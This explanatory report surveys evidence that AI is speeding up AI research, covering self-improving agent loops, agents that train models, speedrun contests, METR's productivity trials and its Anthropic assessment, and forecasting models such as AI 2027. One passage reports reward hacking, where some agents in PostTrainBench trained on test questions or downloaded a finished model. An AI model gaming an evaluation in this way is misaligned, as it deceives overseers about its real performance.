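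An agent could change its harness, the program around the language model, which includes its tools, its instructions and its way of working through a task. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed fixed, as did the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive.

Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%, although the line of agents that led to the final version got worse at iterations 4 and 56 before recovering. The experiment's best evidence of a real feedback loop comes from a comparison run in which the original agent made every change, so improved agents could not help make later changes. Scores in that run rose early, but the gains quickly tapered off.

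Part of the measured gain can be luck, because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. A second experiment used 50 tasks from a benchmark called Polyglot, and its best agent scored 38% on those tasks but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain was almost a third smaller on the full benchmark.

The frozen model limited the SWE-bench run, not the benchmark's maximum, since half the tasks were still unsolved. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the final agent, the score rose to 59.5% without further changes to the agent's code. The same model scored only 19% in the original agent. Budget also limited the run, which took about two weeks, and the paper leaves open whether a longer run would have kept improving.

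Some of the gain may also come from using more computation on each task. The agent's discoveries included making several attempts and having a model pick the best. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on another agent design, cites experiments in which automatic harness rewriting did not consistently beat giving the model more computation when both had the same budget. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) therefore evaluates every version under a fixed budget. It also requires repeated improvements within a run, gains on tasks not used for selection, and a comparison with a strong human-built agent.

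The Darwin Gödel Machine meets some of these conditions. Its final agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results others had checked. The agent developed on SWE-bench also doubled the starting score on Polyglot, but the one developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) cites several later studies in which improvements to harnesses carried over only partly to new tasks.

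### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves other programs rather than its own code. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of candidate programs. A language model alters some of the better ones, an evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats. The user typically supplies the evaluator.

Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made a kernel, a low-level routine used in training Gemini, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this was a small case of AI speeding up the training of its successor. Amdahl's law implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even reducing its running time to zero could not have saved more than that. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency across the whole field improves sixfold each year, which is equivalent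 to a 1% gain about every two days.

People also did much of the work around the loop. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding which constraints and scoring rules would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. If such a system plateaus, the program may be close to optimal, or the evaluator may no longer reward useful changes.

### Loops that can change more of themselves

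Later systems let AI change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. In Hyperagents, the AI can also modify its procedure for making modifications, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains across several domains. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive all of an agent's descendants are, because an agent that programs well may not be good at self-improvement.

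*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) makes the same distinction about AIDE², a system that produced a series of better research agents while the program rewriting them stayed the same. In the growth equation, that unchanging program is like a research staff of constant size. It can keep making progress, but nothing makes that progress accelerate.

A self-improving system also needs a capable enough underlying model to start with. STOP, a 2024 system cited in *Dalek*, used a code-improving program to improve that program's own code. Average performance rose over the iterations with GPT-4 as the underlying model and fell with weaker models.

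In two experiments from November 2026, agents could retrain the model as well as rewrite the harness. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent first improved its harness, which raised its score from 82% to 85% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The improved agent then wrote 48 training examples and trained its model on them, which raised the score to 88%. Each step added three percentage points, but two steps are too few to show a trend. Elsewhere in the study, gains on the target benchmark sometimes came with losses on others, and using a stronger outside model to make the improvements did not consistently help.

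*CoEvoBench* (2026) compared many such runs and found that the first new version usually delivered most of the gain, even though the agents received feedback on every version they tested. The late gains came from revising the harness and then retraining the model to suit it. A frozen model cannot explain this plateau, because the agents could change both the model and the harness. The paper attributes the plateau to the agents' difficulty in learning from the results of a system they had already improved.

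A run can also stall because its measure has become uninformative. In *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), the system changes the measure when gains stay below a threshold for a set number of rounds. It first examines its failures in more detail, then moves to harder problems, and finally to related tasks. If progress resumes, the earlier plateau was at least partly caused by the test.

### Agents that train other models

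*PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a base model, which has only been pretrained, and asks it to raise the model's score on one benchmark. The agent has ten hours on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. It finds or writes the training data, chooses the method and runs the training. In the original results from March, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had trained to follow instructions.

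By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported much better results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. The average covers seven benchmarks, two of which appear separately here.

| Who trained the model further | Average | Using software tools (BFCL) | Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 4.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Agent using GPT-5.5 | 27.5% | 46% | 8% |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% | 47% | 37.2% |
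| Agent using GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% | 93.5% | 13.6% |
| The model's developer | 44.8% | 84% | 49.2% |

The best agent closed about 79% of the gap between the base model and the developer's version. The March averages came from a different mix of base models, so the rise from 23.2% to 36.5% overstates or understates the agents' progress by an unknown amount. The differences within the table are more informative and suggest that a better underlying model lets an agent reach a higher level.

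Comparing agents with developers is unfair to both, because a developer has far more than the agent's ten hours on one chip but must produce a general-purpose model, while the agent can train for a single test. This helps explain how an agent could beat the developer's official version at using tools and still be far behind on open-ended requests.

Reward hacking was also a problem in the March tests, where some agents trained on the test questions or downloaded a finished model.

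Developers can also train agents for this kind of work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates practice tasks in model training and records how agents carry them out, so that a new model can learn from them. Scores on PostTrainBench could therefore rise quickly for the same reason as programming scores, without agents improving equally at choosing what to research.

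### Agents against a long human record

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in the least time. People have worked on it for two years, so researchers can compare agents' progress with the human effort behind each gain. In April, METR (2026) counted 77 records, which had cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four recent records were credited jointly to a person and an AI agent. All four were real but fairly shallow improvements, much like a random sample of recent human contributions.

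In July, METR (2026) ran six agents without human help, starting from record 78 and spending up to $10,000 on each. Agents using GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements. Three newer models kept making gains as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, and each doubling of spending added roughly the same amount. Progress that follows this pattern never levels off completely, but each gain costs twice as much as the one before.

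Opus 4.8 finished with a speed-up of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 with about 1%. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1%, so $10,000 would buy about 4%. By that estimate, Opus 4.8 was better value than people only up to a budget of $3,300. That limit drops to $120 if human progress costs $1,000 per 1%, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. METR thinks its agents wasted money on experiments, but doubts that a cheaper set-up would have raised the final speed-up much.

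Many loops may start fast because they are first catching up with existing research. In the human record, early contributors mostly imported known techniques, at about $200 per 1% improvement. Once they had caught up with the field, the cost rose to $2,500 and then stayed about the same while the training code became twice as fast. The growth equation's β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, was therefore close to zero over that range, though METR doubts that this would hold over a wider one. The Darwin Gödel Machine also started from a deliberately simple agent, so some of its early progress was probably catching up.

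Other speedruns suggest that where agents stall depends on the model and the budget. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs by agents over two weeks in a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, agents began at 3,290 steps, when the latest claimed record was 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of that gap in about a day, and another agent closed 28% in 3.7 days.

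In a speedrun for image recognition, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule, while *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable found new ideas. Strong results on a NanoGPT task were a main reason METR rated Mythos 5.2 well above Fable 5.1 on verifiable work.

### What a small plateau implies for a laboratory

An AI company can remove most of the limits that stop these loops by training new models, buying more chips and replacing benchmarks that have become too easy. Each loop may level off, but overall progress can continue as a series of S-curves if a better model arrives before the gains run out. In a small example of this, the Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose from 50% to 59.5% after a change of model. A plateau with a frozen model is therefore weak evidence that a whole company's progress would level off.

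Continued progress in a small loop would be weak evidence too. In the main NanoGPT contest, training a model with 124 million parameters takes under two minutes, so an agent can test hundreds of ideas in a few days. METR warns that tricks for small models may fail on large ones, though at least one speedrun invention, a training method called Muon, has since helped train frontier-scale models. Pretraining is also only one part of AI research, and an agent that speeds it up may help little with the rest.

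The plateau in *CoEvoBench* is a bigger problem for predictions of rapid self-directed improvement. A laboratory's systems are already highly optimised, so AI agents doing research there would have to find further improvements after the easy ones are gone, which the agents in *CoEvoBench* did badly. The image-recognition result suggests that better models may overcome this weakness, but few experiments have run long enough to show how far.

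### Trials of AI assistance

In most companies AI still works alongside people, and randomised trials can measure how much it helps. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for METR's first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

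Developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of almost 40%. The result is a strong reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. It is weaker evidence about AI's usefulness elsewhere, because these developers knew their code extremely well and their projects averaged over a million lines, with strict standards for new contributions.

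METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. In its February follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the original developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both include no effect.

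By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose a developer has seven tasks that take an hour with or without AI, and three that take ten hours by hand but one hour with AI. AI reduces the total from 37 hours to 10, but if the developer keeps the three long tasks out of the trial, the trial finds no benefit. There is weak evidence of this pattern in the remaining data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, estimated a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

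Some developers also worked on other tasks while an agent was running, so their recorded hours were unreliable. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models cause "material acceleration" and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw data suggest. That is plausible, but it is based more on what developers told METR than on the measured times.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot from November that avoids the reluctance problem by giving everyone AI. All participants had the same task, so nobody could hold tasks back. They had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

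This design measures the gain from one model to the next rather than the total benefit of AI. Repeating it with each new generation of models could show whether human productivity with AI grows exponentially. One comparison cannot show that, and the pilot covered only one task, whose result a computer can measure.

### From faster tasks to faster research

When AI speeds up individual research tasks, overall AI progress speeds up by less. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 1.8 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the researcher's overall work becomes 1.29 times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, software progress rises with labour to the power of 0.55, so it becomes only 1.15 times as fast if compute for experiments stays the same. Counts of finished code can also overstate gains in research. Kwa (2026) argues that an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic does not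 mean eight times as much research, though it probably does mean that researchers have become more than twice as productive.

Task trials can also miss benefits because they compare the time needed for work a developer has already chosen. AI may make it worthwhile to run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Some developers in METR's second trial said they had begun choosing different tasks to suit AI's strengths. Whether that speeds up research depends on how valuable those tasks are, which the recorded hours do not measure.

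## Observation inside AI companies: how much AI already speeds up AI research

Trials of individual tasks cannot show how fast a company improves its models overall. Measuring that requires data that AI companies normally keep private, such as scores for unreleased models and the compute used in each stage of training. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR see much of this data, and METR published its findings on 5 November.

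### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The METR team studied internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

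METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The acceleration factor is the recent growth rate of AECI scores divided by the earlier rate.

| Basis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
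| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

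METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, but it is not confident about this.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can therefore partly examine the 1.9, but they have to take the 80% and the absence of bottlenecks on trust. Publishing everything might not have settled these questions, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

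METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises the redactions. Anthropic's own interests conflicted. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress appeals to investors, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The result also surprised people who seemed well placed to predict it. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

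### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises as two conditions. Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

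Anthropic's public estimates moved towards this threshold during 2026. In April the safety report for Mythos Preview described the acceleration as "well short" of a lasting doubling, with most of the gains in engineering and less in research judgement. In August Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), it had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. By early November a securities filing said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

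The August statement was firmer than the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The uncertainty is too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful, so "not yet by a factor of 2" gave readers a false impression of precision.

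METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks these models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the November findings show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

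METR had criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, more severely. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) considered weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR added that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it. METR later found this kind of speed-up at Anthropic.

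### Shares of code and shares of work

Anthropic reported in its October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This figure doesn't measure how much more research the company completed. A 90% share could mean that engineers write as much code as before while total code output has grown tenfold, or that total code output is unchanged and engineers write a tenth of what they used to.

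The volume of code is more informative, but it can also mislead. In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the real productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code but not its quality.

Anthropic estimates in its September post on the pace of AI development that the share of research and development work Claude leads under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This share comes closer to measuring self-directed improvement than a count of code does, because leading a piece of work involves deciding what to do next. But Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, so the models' errors of judgement affect the result. The share also cannot exceed 100%, so it must eventually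 flatten, and that would not be evidence that capabilities had flattened too.

Other internal tests show fast growth. Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. In a recurring test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The starting code must have left a lot of room for improvement. By comparison, METR's best agent gained 1.5% on the NanoGPT speedrun, where the code was already heavily optimised.

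### From code output to researcher productivity

Kwa tried to work out in July what eight times as much code means for research. Suppose a researcher divides the day between coding and everything else, such as reading, planning and talking to colleagues. If AI helps only with the coding, the simplest production function gives

uplift = M^β

where M is the factor by which code output has risen and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. AI is then as useful to researchers as doing everything 2.8 times as fast.

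This formula assumes a moderate ability to substitute coding for other work. Kwa found that changing the assumption makes surprisingly little difference.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |

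If coding and other work are poor substitutes, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. They could then produce eight times the code only if coding had become enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If the two are good substitutes, researchers spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce that much code. The overall gain is nearly the same in both cases.

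The bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for that, and for AI helping less with high-stakes code, lowers Kwa's estimate of the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers also write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as Kwa's example of a METR tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suspects that, after these corrections, researchers produce only about 2.5 times as much useful code, which would put the uplift at 1.6. But the formula ignores any help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5.

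The quarterly figures can be roughly compared with METR's acceleration factor. The last column below applies Greenblatt's model (labour to the power of 0.55) and then adds unchanged growth in training compute, using the rates from Epoch AI's Rosetta Stone paper. The third-quarter figure comes from Anthropic's October filing and compares output with 2024 alone.

| Quarter | Code per person, compared with the baseline | Uplift (square root) | Implied overall pace |
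|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | over 45 times | 6.7 | 2.0 |

These numbers don't account for code being longer or less useful, so they are probably too high. For late 2025, they explain less than half of a doubling, which fits METR's view that other factors mattered more then. By the second quarter, they imply a pace of about 1.4. The third-quarter number matches a full doubling, but code output jumped more than fivefold that quarter, and nothing suggests that research did the same. Anthropic may have counted code differently, or code may have become so easy to produce that its volume no longer tracks useful work.

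Researchers' own estimates are higher. Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain at about fourfold in March and informally at about twelvefold by the autumn. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was even as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. A gain in speed usually overstates the gain in value because people often do more low-value tasks when those tasks become quick.

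### From doubled progress to research labour

Cotra works in the opposite direction, starting from METR's finding that progress has doubled and asking how much extra labour that would take.

If training compute grows no faster than before, the whole acceleration in effective compute has to come from better algorithms, so the rate of algorithmic progress must more than double. Cotra estimates that it must increase two- to threefold.

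Cotra also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that experiment compute keeps growing along its old path. In the production function, labour must then rise by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, so a two- to threefold increase in progress requires a four- to ninefold increase in labour.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months the necessary uplift may be about tenfold, as if every researcher could do ten days of work in one day. Having ten times as many researchers would usually help less, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person.

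The answer depends heavily on the acceleration factor at the start. The table repeats the first two steps with the Rosetta Stone growth rates.

| Overall pace | Required pace of algorithmic progress | Required research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 1.5 (lower end of METR's interval) | 1.9 times | 3.7 times |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.7 times | 7 times |
| 2.8 (upper end) | 4.3 times | 19 times |

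Each row attributes the whole acceleration to AI. If AI causes only 80% of it, the required labour in the third row falls from 7 times to about 5 times. Faster growth in experiment compute, which Tadepalli considers likely, would also lower the requirement. If experiment compute has risen to twice its old trend, the required labour falls from 7 times to 3.5 times. METR's confidence about training compute does not show whether experiment compute has grown faster, because the two are separate inputs.

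The step from about seven- to tenfold is the least secure. If ideas get harder to find at the rate β = 1 in the growth equation, a one-time increase in labour speeds up progress only temporarily. An acceleration of algorithmic progress to 2.7 times its old pace would fade to 1.3 times after six months and 1.1 times after a year. Holding it at 2.7 times for six months would require research effort nearly 12 times its trend, but tenfold labour supplies only 3.2 times under Cotra's equal weights. If AI did sustain a doubled pace for that long, ideas must have been getting harder to find more slowly than β = 1 implies, or other inputs must have helped. The first explanation is possible, since METR found that gains became almost no harder to make over part of the NanoGPT record.

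Kwa's estimate of 2.5 and Cotra's of 10 therefore conflict less than they appear to. Kwa used second-quarter data and counted only help with code, while Cotra's estimate is for October and covers all research work. Much of the remaining gap disappears if the true acceleration factor is closer to 1.4 than to 1.9. Cotra considers the tenfold estimate very uncertain and notes that it agrees with the staff's twelvefold estimate, but self-reports have been too unreliable for that agreement to add much support.

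### Other explanations for the faster pace

An acceleration factor divides the recent pace of progress by the pace in a reference period, so a slow reference period makes it larger. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent AECI trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 in the reference period. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20 points a year, the factor would be below 1.5. METR lists an unusually slow reference period among the reasons its estimate could be too high, and does not rule this out.

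The figure for all developers makes this more plausible. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's figures for the earlier period may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to real progress and 1.4 too low.

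METR's time horizons fit the first reading better, because their growth did not speed up further in November. They cover public models from several companies, and OpenAI had set much of the earlier pace. If OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times, as nostalgebraist argued, Anthropic's recent pace could look exceptional compared with its own past without being exceptional for the industry. Time horizons for the strongest models are too imprecise to settle this, and they leave out Anthropic's unreleased models.

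According to Mowshowitz, one could argue from public models alone that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at their old rate. Scores for unreleased models are evidence against this, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. There may also have been both a jump and faster growth. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits the points quite well. If so, part of the apparent doubling came from one unusually large model, and the continuing acceleration is smaller than the main estimate, though still inside METR's interval.

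Reinforcement learning could have produced a temporary boost without any help from AI, and *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a slowdown on that reasoning. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It judges that AI now causes most of the acceleration, which implies that such a boost is no longer the main cause, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Outsiders cannot tell whether METR had strong evidence against a lasting effect from reinforcement learning or simply found AI assistance a more convincing explanation.

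Benchmark tuning is the hardest explanation to rule out with AECI data, because every point on the chart is a benchmark score. The tests are also increasingly saturated. METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks and says the link to broader real-world ability is uncertain.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Davidson considers the report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than readers thought, and moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating once it does. Continued acceleration requires a feedback loop with three stages.

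In the first stage, more capable models provide more research labour. If METR is right, two years' worth of progress at the old pace produced a very large increase in labour, so Davidson now considers the link between capability and labour much stronger than before.

The second stage is from labour to total research effort, including experiments. The findings are evidence against the strictest view of the compute bottleneck, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing unless compute also accelerates. A milder bottleneck could still appear later. If a chip shortage caps research at several times its present pace, a doubling is too small to reveal the cap. In the first version of his essay, published six days earlier, Davidson wrote that the report "rules out" strong bottleneck views. The revised version makes a more cautious claim about only the most extreme view. This claim is better supported,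 because METR could not discuss its analysis of specific bottlenecks.

Progress could also slow if training runs stopped growing, because the gains from some algorithms, like those that Gundlach and colleagues studied, depend on scale. Anthropic's compute was still growing during METR's assessment, so the report contains no test of what happens when the number of chips is fixed.

In the third stage, research effort leads to more capable models. Davidson points out that doubts about the first stage strengthen the case for this one. If AI did not supply the extra labour, the same effort produced more progress than expected, unless hiring or experiment compute had also accelerated. Davidson concludes that the loop "could still go either way".

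A rough calculation using the test Cunningham and colleagues proposed leaves the same uncertainty. Their loop sustains an acceleration if each ECI point raises research productivity by about 15%. If Cotra is right about the tenfold uplift, and all of it arose in a year when the AECI rose by 29 points, each point added about 8%. With r at 1, the strength of the loop is about 0.5, half of what it needs to sustain itself, and a shortage of experiment compute would lower it further. With r at 1.9, the higher estimate for language models, it would be just under 1. The calculation assumes that a point on the AECI equals a point on the ECI. It also averages over a year in which AI's help was probably growing quickly, so the loop could be stronger now than these figures suggest.

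Whether the pace of progress doubles once or keeps rising makes a large difference within a few years. If it doubles once and then holds steady, Anthropic makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace every year, or six years' worth in three years. Time horizons would still grow exponentially, with a shorter doubling time. If the pace doubles again each year, the company makes two, four and then eight years' worth, or 14 in total, and growth is superexponential. Both paths give the same two years' worth in the first year, which is all METR has measured. The rise in the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 is a weak hint that the pace was still increasing, but it is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

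## Forecasts: what modellers and researchers expect, and their record

Forecasters have to choose between paths like these before there is enough data to tell them apart. Many use a model with a particular growth curve built in, and much of the forecast follows from that curve.

### How AI 2027 built in acceleration

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo broke with OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to produce such a forecast.

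A timelines model came with the story. It estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder, able to do an AI company's programming far faster and more cheaply than its engineers. In the simpler of its two versions, the 80% time horizon starts at 15 minutes in 2025 and first doubles in 4.5 months. On the accelerating curve, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In hours, with t in months, this gives

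H = 0.25 × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

The horizon becomes infinite at month 45, whatever its starting value. The table compares this curve with one that has a constant doubling time. Neither curve accounts for AI's help with research. The first two targets are the horizons that two of the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need.

| Start and target | Doublings needed | Months if doublings shrink | Months if doubling time is constant |
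|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 working months | 10 | 29 | 45 |
| 15 minutes to 10 working years | 16 | 37 | 73 |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 working years | 52 | 45 | 234 |

This insensitivity was central to a long 2025 critique by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. When someone ran the published simulation with the 15-nanosecond start, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, though, probably because the forecasters gave ordinary exponential growth about as much weight as the accelerating curve. So the starting data mattered for some runs, but hardly at all for those that predicted the most dramatic progress.

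A broader complaint was that the modellers had assumed the curve instead of inferring it from data. They chose the 10% by judgement and gave no uncertainty range. When titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's data, both matched about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other only a few months. The formula for AI's help with research had a similar weakness. When applied to past years, it implied that AI had sped up progress by at least two-thirds since 2022, while one of the forecasters had put the effect at 3% to 30%.

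Eli Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He agreed that a widely shared graph did not show a typical run of the model and that the choice of accelerating function was fairly arbitrary. But he argued that a forecast has to include important factors even when nobody has data on them, and that leaving acceleration out is also an assumption. He thought doublings should eventually get easier, because people probably need fewer new skills to go from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks than from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks.

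That is a fair argument for acceleration at very long horizons, but it gives little reason to expect acceleration between 15 minutes and a few weeks, the range that produces the model's early dates. Lifland said that anyone who rejects built-in acceleration should think superhuman coders by the end of 2027 much less likely, but still give them more than a 10% chance.

### The successor model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a replacement, the *AI Futures Model*. It still extends METR's trend to the time horizon at which AI could do all of a company's coding, but the trend can now steepen or flatten depending on growth in compute and staff and on AI's help with research. Once coding is automated, the model tracks research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. By then, faster coding adds less and less because the company runs short of compute for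 experiments.

In a simulation, AI progress can keep accelerating even without more chips if research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh ideas getting harder to find. Each doubling of AI's contribution to research then takes less time than the last. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. With the new model's median settings, each takes 20% more time than the one before, and doublings get shorter in only 38% of simulations. In the rest, AI may still reach superintelligence as people add compute, or the acceleration may fade until the company has more compute.

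With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the accelerating version of the old model. About two years of the difference came from a smaller effect of AI on research before full coding automation, and about one year each from new parameter estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of experiment compute. New data explained little of it. Part of the change corrected an error in the old model, which had implicitly set β to zero in the growth equation, so that a permanent doubling of research effort doubled the growth rate forever.

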